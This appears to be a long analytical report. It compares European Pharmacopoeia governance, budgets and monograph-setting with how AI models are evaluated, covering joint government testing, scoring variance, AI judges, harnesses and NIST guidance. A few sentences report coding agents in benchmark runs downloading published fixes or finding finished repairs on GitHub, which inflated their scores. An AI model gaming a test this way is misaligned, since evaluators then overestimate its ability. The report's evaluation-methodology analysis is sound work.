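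The EDQM publishes the draft in *Pharmeuropa*, its free online journal, where anyone can comment. National authorities also review the drafts there, according to the EDQM's *Co-operation with international partners*, and those responsible for national pharmacopoeias meet monthly. The expert group deals with the comments and sends a final version to the Commission for the vote.

The choice of data can affect which companies stay in the market. Suppose three companies make the same drug, and their batches typically contain 0.08%, 0.12% and 0.19% of one impurity. A limit of 0.2% would let all three keep selling the drug. A limit of 0.15% would force the third company to improve its process or leave the market, and a limit of 0.10% would force the second to do so too. If the impurity is harmless at all of these levels, toxicology cannot determine which limit to choose, and the first company has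 a commercial reason to argue for the strictest one.

An industry expert can make that argument in the group but has no vote in the Commission. Delegates could still have ties to industry, however, because Article 5 requires them to be competent but not independent. Any rule about conflicts of interest has to come from the governments that appoint them or from the Commission's own rules of procedure.

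### Where the money comes from

Under Article 10, the member states pay the convention's common expenses, but in practice customers pay nearly all of them. The 2020 figures below come from the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2019)14 on the European Pharmacopoeia budget for 2020-2021* (2019). The 2022 and 2025 figures come from its draft budget for 2024 to 2027 (Council of Europe, 2023). The 2022 figures are actual amounts, and the others are planned.

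| Millions of euros | 2020 (budget) | 2022 (actual) | 2025 (draft budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions from states | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Sales and activities | 63.1 | 73.3 | 84.1 |
| Interest and other income | less than 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Spending, including grants for investment | 57.7 | 59.4 | 79.1 |
| Surplus | 8.3 | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| States' share of the year's income | 4.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

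(The 2020 column leaves out €41.8 million carried over from the year before.)

The states' total contribution has barely changed, while planned sales rose by a third in five years. Individual contributions are small. In 2020 France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom each paid €380,401, and nine states paid the minimum of €5,694, enough to buy 72 reference standards at €79 a vial.

The Council of Europe's (2023) financial statements for 2022 combine income from reference standards, publications, samples and certificates for ingredients into one figure of about €73 million, so they don't show how much comes from the Pharmacopoeia itself and how much from reference standards. The certificates are a substantial business of their own, with 442 new and 1,416 revised ones issued by the EDQM in 2023.

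The budget also pays for the EDQM's committees on blood transfusion, organ transplants, cosmetics and food packaging, so a company that buys a caffeine standard probably helps pay for guidance on blood banks. Joint programmes with the EU were also due to bring in €2.3 million between 2024 and 2027 for work on biological standards, the network of official laboratories and standard terminology.

Much of the surplus goes into an investment account. This account received €17.3 million from earlier results in 2022 and held €70.0 million at the end of the year (Council of Europe, 2023). That balance was more than the EDQM spent in all of 2022, and almost €45 million of it was set aside for an investment programme for 2030.

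A group of member states' representatives met in October 2025 to discuss whether the EDQM could pay for health work that belongs to the Council of Europe's ordinary budget, which normally depends on contributions from all 46 members (Council of Europe, *Informal meeting of the GR-PBA*, 2025). The revised budget for 2026 and 2027 was approved three weeks later (Council of Europe, *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 18 November 2025*, 2025). If governments agree to have the EDQM pay, buyers of reference standards will in effect be paying a small tax for unrelated public health work.

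### Customers who cannot vote or leave

The companies that the Pharmacopoeia regulates buy its standards, supply data for its monographs and give it raw materials. The Council's accounts value the donated materials at €1.4 million for 2022, about half of what all the member states contributed in cash that year. The experts' time is probably worth more. If 800 experts each gave ten working days a year at €500 a day (the number of days and the daily rate are guesses), their time would be worth €4 million, and their employers, including companies, would pay for most of it.

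This could bias the Pharmacopoeia in the companies' favour. An expert group that depends on manufacturers for data sees only the impurities they chose to look for. A limit that would drive a major supplier off the market will meet well-informed resistance, while patients, who would gain from a lower limit, rarely have a chemist to argue for them. But the companies' interests also conflict, as the invented example shows, and the national delegations can reject a text that is too lenient.

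Income from reference standards may create a different bias. The EDQM earns nothing from the titration of diclofenac sodium, which needs no reference standard. If a revised monograph replaced the titration with chromatography, every laboratory that ran the assay would have to buy official vials or calibrate its own standard against them. Because there are good scientific reasons to prefer the more specific method, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether income ever plays a part. The safeguard is that the EDQM's staff have no vote either. The EDQM also has no shareholders, but the draft budget for 2025 provided for 25 additional jobs funded from its earnings, so it still has reasons to want those earnings to grow.

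Customers in the 39 member states cannot buy an official standard from anyone else, so the EDQM is under little commercial pressure to keep prices low and stocks full. The Council sets targets instead. The EDQM is supposed to have at least 99% of its standards available at any time, and it achieved 99.8% in 2022. With a catalogue of about 3,170, a 99% rate would leave about 32 standards out of stock. Buyers outside the member states have more choice, so they may exert some commercial pressure.

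Relying on sales also has clear advantages. A body funded by 39 governments would have to renegotiate its income with all of them, and the flat contributions suggest that increases would be hard to get. Sales income grows as the texts are used more. It also lets a country with very little money have an equal vote without anyone subsidising it directly.

### Do shared monographs weaken biological medicines?

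The sharpest dispute with industry concerns biological medicines, which living cells produce and whose molecules vary with the cells and the process. The Pharmacopoeia's monographs for these medicines normally take account of several manufacturers' products. Some companies object that this produces "a standard of inferior quality" that ignores the clinical evidence and which properties matter most. GaBI Online's *The European Pharmacopoeia monographs for biotherapeutic products* (2017) reports the objection from a paper by Emmanuelle Charton, a head of division at the EDQM, so the account comes from the side being criticised.

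An invented example shows what worries them. Company A's antibody has always contained 5% to 10% of a certain sugar variant, and its clinical trials tested only that range. Company B's version contains 8% to 15%, which its own trials support. A monograph that covers both must allow 5% to 15%. If A's process drifts to 14%, the batch meets the monograph, although nobody has shown that A's product works at that level. B's trials don't show it either, because the two products may differ elsewhere in the molecule.

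But company A must also meet the specification in its own licence, which the authority can keep at 5% to 10%. A batch at 14% would then breach the licence even though the monograph allows it. So the monograph's wide limit does little harm as long as authorities keep the limits in individual licences tight.

Charton replies that comparing several products and test procedures gives the experts a forum for reaching consensus and makes the resulting standard more robust. This is persuasive for test methods, because a procedure that works on two companies' antibodies is more likely to work in an independent laboratory than one tested only on its inventor's. It is much less persuasive for limits, because comparing A with B doesn't show whether A is safe at 14%. One solution is for the monograph to set the method and leave some limits to the licensing authority.

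Both the original manufacturers and the EDQM have money at stake. The manufacturers have reason to dislike published methods and official standards because these help makers of biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines whose patents have expired. The EDQM sells the standards, and it now has one for the antibody golimumab. This suggests that the objection did not stop the Commission from writing monographs for antibodies, though Charton conceded that the complexity of the molecules and the choice of tests make such texts difficult.

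### Paying to read the rules

Companies must comply with the Pharmacopoeia, and they must pay to read it. The online edition has a 365-day licence, according to CPHI Online's *European Pharmacopoeia 12th Edition*. Users lose access when the licence lapses, whereas they could keep a printed copy after their subscription ended.

The expense matters little to a drug company, but it is a burden for those who want to check a company's work without being paid to, such as a journalist, a patient group or a researcher at a poor university. There is also an objection of principle, that people should be able to read the law for free. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a March 2024 case about toy safety, ruling that harmonised technical standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The case did not concern the Pharmacopoeia, but EU medicines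 law makes its texts compulsory too.

Paid access is usually defended as a way to fund the work, which explains why the text is not free today but isn't a strong reason to keep charging for it. The accounts do not show the income from publications separately, so the cost of making the text free is uncertain. If publications brought in a tenth of the planned €84.1 million, for example, replacing that money would mean roughly quadrupling the states' contributions. France would pay about €1.5 million a year instead of €380,000, which is not much for a national government. The EDQM could also make up part of the difference by raising the price of vials, which cost money to produce, unlike serving a web page to one more reader. Users can already read the drafts in *Pharmeuropa* for free, but the drafts are not binding.

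### One vote can stop a text

The Commission adopts dozens of texts a year, and each requires unanimity, so the 39 delegations must be settling most of their differences beforehand, in the expert groups, in the comments on drafts and in the monthly meetings of national authorities. If each delegation had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, about a third of all texts would fail. At 5%, six out of seven would.

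With three sessions a year, a draft that just misses one waits about four months for the next. The text then becomes binding nine months after publication, so a finished draft that misses one session can take more than a year to become a compulsory test. Drafting, laboratory work and the comment period add to that time.

The Pharmacopoeia needs every voting country's consent, so it could drift towards the lax compromises that Belgium's government criticised in the WHO's book. It probably does better than that book because its delegates answer to states that will have to apply the text, and because any voting country can veto a limit it considers too weak or too tight.

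In return, no country has to enforce a test that its own experts voted against. Under majority rule, a government that lost the vote would still have to make the monograph an official standard at home, and its inspectors might not put much effort into enforcing it. A delegation that has doubts but no strong objection can abstain, which lets the text through. Speed matters most when a dangerous product is already on the market, and then the authorities can order recalls and use unofficial tests while the Commission works on the text, as they did with heparin.

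### Taking a test out of the book

Removing a test needs the same agreement as adding one, and it can take longer. For many years, for example, some monographs required general animal safety tests, in which a laboratory injected a sample of a batch into a few animals to check for unexpected harm. In the test for abnormal toxicity, the laboratory injected five mice and passed the batch if all of them were alive a day later.

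The test was a weak safeguard. If a fault in a batch would kill one mouse in ten, the test would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), because all five mice would survive. It could also fail a good batch because a mouse died of an unrelated cause. Meanwhile, manufacturers had gained better process controls and more specific tests for contaminants.

Before the Commission could delete a test's general chapter, it had to revise the dozens of monographs that referred to that chapter. The rabbit pyrogen test, for example, which detected fever-causing contamination by checking whether injected rabbits' temperatures rose, took years to remove. In 2021 the Commission decided to phase it out over about five years, and in June 2024 it adopted 57 revised texts that no longer required rabbits. The 12th Edition, which began to apply in January 2026, no longer contains the general animal safety tests.

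When an animal test is retired, another method usually has to replace it. To detect pyrogens, laboratories can use human blood cells, which release signalling molecules on contact with a substance that causes fever. The EDQM's department for biological standards develops such replacements as part of its work, so the body that retires an animal test has often helped to test its successor.

Deleting an animal test from the Pharmacopoeia does not end its use everywhere. A company whose licence lists the test has to get the licence changed, and one that exports to a country that still requires the test must keep using animals for those batches. The EDQM has therefore also pressed for changes to the WHO's guidelines, which many countries follow. It took part in a review of the guidelines' animal testing requirements led by Britain's National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction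 of Animals in Research. The review went to a WHO expert committee in October 2023.

### A private pharmacopoeia with public force

The United States reaches much the same result without a treaty. A group of doctors founded the US Pharmacopeia, a private non-profit organisation, in 1820. Volunteer experts write and approve its texts. No government has a vote or a veto, though FDA staff join the discussions as liaisons.

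The US Pharmacopeia gets its legal force from Congress. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a drug sold under a name that appears in the Pharmacopeia counts as adulterated if its strength, quality or purity falls below the Pharmacopeia's standard, unless the label plainly states the difference. The organisation behind the Pharmacopeia publishes the test methods, and the FDA enforces them. If the FDA finds a test insufficient, it must tell the organisation, and it can write its own test if the problem is not fixed within a reasonable time. European authorities must also report an insufficient monograph, but the Commission can still fail to agree on a revision.

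The US Pharmacopeia does not need unanimity among states, which helps it act fast in an emergency. Citizens have less control over who writes its rules, though, because they cannot vote out a private body's experts as they can a government. Its financial incentives are much the same as the European Pharmacopoeia's, as it also depends heavily on selling reference standards to the companies that must meet its tests.

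Two pharmacopoeias also mean two sets of tests for a company that sells in both markets. The European, US and Japanese pharmacopoeias align their texts through the Pharmacopoeial Discussion Group, which India joined as the fourth member in October 2023. The members have to agree on a common text before each adopts it by its own procedure. In Europe, this requires a further vote in Strasbourg, where a single delegation can still block the text.

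## Do AI testers get the same result when they test the same model?

The nearest thing in AI to a collaborative study took place in October and November 2024, when government AI testers first compared results. Institutes from Singapore, the UK and the US each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that others can download and run. The institutes belonged to a network of government AI testing bodies called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Laboratories that disagree about a medicine can go back to one official method, but the institutes had no such method, and they wanted to learn more about their own methods than about the model.

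### Three institutes, one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the three institutes' scores on two benchmarks. GSM8K consists of word problems from school mathematics. SQuAD 2.0 consists of passages and questions about them, including some questions that the passages don't answer. The SQuAD score, from 0 to 100, combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains.

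| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 | Instructions for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, without examples |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, without examples, with step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, Singapore and the US gave the model the same eight worked examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was parsing, which is how the software picks the final answer out of the model's text. The other was the token limit, which caps how much the model can write (a token is a word or part of one). A model that reasons step by step gives its answer last, so when the limit cuts it off before then, the software marks the problem wrong even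 if the model was about to solve it.

The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, with stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5. The difference may not be due to chance alone, since the UK apparently used different worked examples.

The institutes had reason to look for a fault because their scores disagreed. If all three had cut the model's answers short in the same way, they would have agreed on roughly 90%, and nobody would have had much reason to read the logs. An error in the assigned content of a reference standard stays hidden in the same way, because it affects the results of every laboratory that uses the standard alike.

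The US and UK institutes' scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed by 9.4 points because they used different elicitation methods. The US institute spent extra time on its instructions and let the model reason before answering, while the UK institute used a plain prompt. Neither had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap.

The exercise fell short of a collaborative study in two ways. The EDQM sends every laboratory a protocol to follow, whereas the three institutes discovered many of their differences afterwards. The EDQM also makes sure that the vials are alike, whereas testers of an open model may run different versions of it or copies compressed to save memory. The Network lists both as things that can change a score.

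### Languages and agents

The Network's second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, compared test results across languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Singapore put questions in ten languages to two open models, AI judges marked the answers, and people who knew each language checked the marks. The AI judges' results looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also found room for interpretation within a single language and asked for more detailed marking rules.

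For the cybersecurity part, the institutes agreed on the prompts beforehand, which saved them time reviewing the results. But the UK ran both cybersecurity benchmarks itself, so the exercise couldn't show whether another institute would have got the same scores.

The third exercise, on agents, was published in July 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Half of it tested, in nine languages, whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the two AI judges marking the agents' behaviour disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

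In the other half, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two cybersecurity benchmarks. This time they all started with the same randomness setting, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each varied part of the setup. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and changing a single tool or prompt had no significant effect. When the testers read the transcripts, they found that in 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, the models had run into bugs in the virtual computers they were using. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

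In these exercises, testers' results differed because of mistakes, chance and differences in elicitation. Testers can find mistakes by reading logs, and they can repeat a test to see how much results vary by chance. Differences in elicitation remain after both steps, and testers can remove them only by agreeing on how much help the model should get.

### Running the same test again

Chance alone can change a score by many points. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran one agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require software tools, and changed nothing between runs. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation would be slightly lower, at 4.7 points, if the agent had an independent 69.4% chance of success on every task.

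In the invented example at the start, two testers got 62% and 71% for the same model, and extra safeguards applied at 65% or above. With an SD of 5.4 points, two testers with identical set-ups would differ by 9 points or more about a quarter of the time. If the model's long-run average were 69.4%, about one run in five would fall below 65%, and the safeguards would not apply. Averaging four runs would cut that chance to about one in twenty.

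Scores usually vary less between runs on larger benchmarks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues that ran unchanged set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even when the testers set the model's randomness to zero. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a comparison with only 15 tasks per run. Changing the harness moved one model's score by 27 points, or four tasks, but chance alone could move it by 13.

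### When an AI judge does the marking

Some of the scatter in LiveMCPBench comes from the marking. In every run, an AI model writes new criteria for each task and an AI judge applies them, so the same performance can pass in one run and fail in another. The agent also redid the tasks in each run, so it is impossible to tell from the 23 runs how much of the scatter came from the judge.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how consistently an AI model judges the same answers. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions and decided which was better or called a tie. Repeating this with the same answers and instructions moved the overall score by only about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the questions. The changes mostly cancelled out, with 56 questions moving towards one model and 49 towards the other between the first two runs.

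Replacing GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed the overall score by 0.18 points and the outcome on 38.3% of the questions. Two testers with different judges could therefore publish almost the same score and disagree about more than a third of the answers. That may not matter for ranking two models, but it matters a great deal if the judge has to decide whether a particular agent leaked a customer's data.

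Yorke also told the judge to return only its verdict, without reasoning first, and left out some other instructions. Repeat runs now disagreed on 5.6% of the questions instead of 21.2%. But the judge also called ties on 43.5% of the questions, up from 18.5%, and the overall score fell by about four points. The study did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so it doesn't show which set was closer to the truth.

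Graders can reach different verdicts on the same attempts. When Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review one agent's attempts at all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks, the experts rejected the AI judge's verdict on 29 of them.

### Mistakes in the test itself

Fixed marking rules can also be wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks, two of which relied mainly on fixed rules, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92. In one task, a user cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the marking rule required the answer to contain "1628", a total that included flights the user had asked to cancel. Every tester using the official rule will mark the correct answer wrong, so comparing their results won't reveal the error.

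Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, looked for such faults by running ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in all. They identified 15 recurring problems, some of which could shift a model's score by more than 80 points. For example, the software for one benchmark cut off the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it was cut off before giving an answer and scored almost nothing. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before marking raised its score by 85.9 points.

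Using a different rule to extract the answer changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. A badly chosen rule therefore has little effect on most models' scores, which makes the fault easy to miss until somebody tests a model that writes its answers differently.

The researchers then ran all the benchmarks with one harness that standardised settings such as the prompt format and the marking rule. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Rankings therefore depend substantially on the settings, but the new rankings aren't necessarily right. The harness uses an AI judge, and some of its choices, such as whether to give partial credit, have reasonable alternatives.

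In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in the prompt. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, varied by 18 to 29 points in three small open models, and the choice of character could put any of the three first. These figures are the gaps between the best and worst of 30 characters, so two testers who both used a line break would not see such a difference. The models are also old by now. Still, no rule would have stopped a tester from using a hash sign.

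Mistakes can raise scores too. Liu and Han allowed internet access in early runs and found that in 71% of attempts by two families of models, the agent had downloaded the published fix for the fault it was meant to repair. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. A tester who had not read the transcripts would have overestimated the models' ability.

### One model, four scores

Differences between harnesses are harder to classify, because a harness can contain a mistake or simply give the model better tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often matters more than the choice of model. One of its examples is SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix faults or add features in real software. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on it with one harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, a harness made by the model's developer,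 Anthropic.

Zhang and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company with a search tool for coding agents. The lower figure comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which gives 45.89% with a margin of 3.6 points. The origin of the higher one is less clear, because the software company Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported and nobody outside can tell what settings produced it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives two more scores for the same model.

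| Who reported the score | Harness | Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | SWE-Agent | 45.9% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 51.4% |
| Anthropic, as quoted by CAIS | Not given | 51.6% |
| Self-reported, as listed by Quesma | Claude Code | 55.4% |

The tests probably differed in more than the harness. Scale Labs allowed 250 turns per task, while CAIS allowed 100 minutes. CAIS also blocked access to GitHub and hid each project's edit history, because agents had been finding the finished repairs there. Different limits or leaked answers could therefore have contributed to the 9.5-point gap between the top and bottom scores, along with the harness.

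CAIS made a cleaner comparison by running OpenAI's models with two harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% and 50.7%. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 54.4% for GPT-5.4 mini, so even with Codex, CAIS's scores were 3.0 and 3.7 points lower.

### Does the harness matter as much as that?

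Most such comparisons run each combination once, so chance may account for part of the gap. Liu and Han reran unchanged set-ups to measure how much results vary by chance. They tested seven models with three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which has a single command-line tool. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks in a typical comparison, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%.

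No harness was best for every model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, although one harness sends the model far more instructions than the other. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

But some combinations did badly. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses on the larger set. The model's answers sometimes hit the output limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue. The token limit had hurt Singapore's GSM8K score in a similar way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A tester who had tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode.

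METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little difference. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It compared Claude Code with its own simple harness on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with its own more elaborate harness on GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled its results many times to see how firm they were, Claude Code beat the simple harness in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce.

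The strongest evidence against Zhang and colleagues comes from Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, three times each, with Terminus-2 and with the harness made by the model's developer. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 45 points, compared with 9 points between the best and worst harness.

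That ratio depends on which models the researchers chose. Their eight ranged from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest, so a wide gap is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. In their example, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used one harness. Both findings can be true. The ratio doesn't matter when two testers use the same model, and a 9-point harness effect is enough to put that model on either side of the 65% threshold.

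Shi and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark, Harbor-Index, from 82 hard tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% with the Codex harness and 19.5% with Terminus-2, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% with Claude Code. Whether GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 therefore depended on GPT-5.5's harness. However, each score comes from a single run, and the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores is seven tasks.

The harness affects model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, though the second could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58.

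### When both testers are right

US and UK testers got 82.7 and 73.3 for Llama 3.1 405B on SQuAD 2.0, and both can be right because they measured different things. The US score shows what the model can do with good instructions, and the UK score shows what it does with plain ones. By contrast, if two careful laboratories get 97% and 94% for the same tablets, at least one of them is wrong.

An authority worried about a dangerous ability should care more about the higher score, since a determined criminal would also refine the instructions. Someone choosing a model for ordinary office staff might learn more from the lower one. The Network similarly concluded from the first exercise that the right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test, and the institutes found it useful to report results for several levels of effort.

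Taking the highest score would let chance affect the result again. The agent that averaged 69.4% on LiveMCPBench scored 76.8% in its best run, so a tester who reported only that run would overstate its ability by more than 7 points. A safer procedure is to find the best settings on a few tasks, fix them, and then run the full test. UK AISI recommends quick trials of this kind before a full evaluation.

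Settings that suit one model may lower another's performance. In the 2025 cybersecurity tests, one model's accuracy fell as the institutes raised the randomness setting, while the other model was largely unaffected. If every tester used the same high setting, their results for the first model could agree closely and still understate what it can do. Tuning the settings separately would probably bring each tester closer to the model's best performance, but would make their scores harder to compare.

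## Which written methods for testing AI come closest to a monograph, and do any bind?

A monograph for Llama 3.1 405B would have fixed most of the choices that separated the US and UK scores, including the instructions, worked examples, token limit and marking rule. It would also have set a limit for the score. A text about AI testing can therefore fairly be judged by whether two competent testers who follow it on the same model have to reach the same verdict. None of the main texts ensures this. The best of them resemble the Pharmacopoeia's general chapters, which mostly leave the limits to individual monographs.

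### What the American guides fix

Much of the written guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement body. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US member of the International Network.

NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guide to ordinary benchmark runs, is voluntary, and NIST calls its contents "preliminary best practices". It covers automated evaluations, in which software or an AI judge marks the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide explains how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST published it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, including one from researchers on agent reliability (Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)). No final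 version seems to have followed, and the International Network was still citing the draft in July.

In February 2026, NIST published a companion on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It separates two things a single score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the benchmark's questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

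In an invented example, a model answers 140 of a benchmark's 200 questions right every time and the other 60 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, because rerunning the test would change nothing. Its generalised accuracy is less certain, since another 200 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder for it, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%. If extra safeguards apply when the whole interval lies above 65%, only a tester who reports benchmark accuracy will apply them, although one who reports generalised accuracy has the same data and has also followed the guide. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator and recommends stating it. The Pharmacopoeia's General Notices, by comparison, specify even how to round a result before comparing it with the limit.

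The next draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), is further from a monograph. It describes a four-stage method by which an organisation builds an assessment to suit its own goals. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The comment period ran from 7 August to 6 October. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests", which is the kind of test a monograph sets. Two organisations that followed the TEVV-Athlon perfectly would probably end up with different tasks and different scores, which is fine for a hospital choosing software but useless for settling a dispute.

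The newest draft, SP 2400-801, concerns uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that President Trump told federal agencies in September to use for AI.)

### The route to an international standard

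NIST has also tried to start an international standard on AI testing through SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Under the plan in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), NIST would write a preliminary draft and a private-sector American committee would decide whether to propose it to SC 42. If SC 42 took it up, NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor, and it did not expect to maintain the text.

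The planned standard would be a framework for designing tests. It would define terms, explain when each kind of evaluation is suitable, and put the methods in an appendix, because the field "is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". NIST wanted it to fit alongside existing ISO/IEC guidance on AI testing, and based its structure partly on an ISO/IEC standard on the general concepts of software testing.

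The outline includes a demanding definition of testing, in NIST's wording a "strictly specified determination" of measurable characteristics by a repeatable procedure. By that definition, the US and UK institutes ran two different tests when they evaluated the same model on SQuAD 2.0. But the definition requires a strictly specified procedure without supplying one. Even a finished ISO/IEC standard would be voluntary unless a law or a contract required it.

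### The International Network's guide

The most specific advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. They based it on NIST's draft and wrote it for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It covers only existing automated tests, and not how to build a test or interpret the results. It also leaves out safeguard testing, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and agents. For agents, it refers testers to NIST AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR, among others.

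The Network says that marking should always use the same criteria and graders for all the models under comparison, but that how strictly to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which prompt works better should hold the settings constant, while someone who wants to know what a model can do has to adapt them to the model.

The guide is precise about some of the steps. Evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another, which they don't look at until the tuning is finished. As a starting point, the Network suggests two to five tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. This stops testers from fitting their prompts to the tasks that count, but it also makes the final score noisier. Take a benchmark of 200 tasks and a model with an independent 70% chance on each.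 On all 200 tasks it would score below 65% about one time in 20. On a final set of 40 it would do so about one time in five. (The Network does add that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages.)

Elsewhere the guide lists the options and asks evaluators to choose one and document it. The rule for combining repeated attempts at a task is a good example. Suppose that a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and that the tester gives it three attempts at each. The Network names three common ways to turn the attempts into a score:

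| Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 40% |
| A task counts if most attempts succeed | 35% |
| A task counts if any attempt succeeds | 78% |

The model scores above a 65% threshold under the last rule and below it under the other two. An evaluator can justify any of the three. The last rule suits a test of dangerous abilities, where one success can be enough to cause harm, and the average suits a test of office work. Two testers with different purposes could therefore use different rules and both be following the guide.

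The Network has something like a system suitability test. Providers may serve different versions of the same model, including compressed or misconfigured ones, so evaluators should first run the few exploratory tasks and see whether the results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones. The Network sets no numerical limit like the Pharmacopoeia's, which may require a peak-to-valley ratio of at least 1.5, for example. With five tasks, a limit would not help much. If a correctly served model solves 70% of such tasks and a compressed copy solves 50%, a tester who requires at least three correct answers out of five would still accept the compressed copy half the time. The check would catch a serious fault, such as the line-break rule that cut off Qwen3.6 before it could answer.

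### General chapters with no monographs

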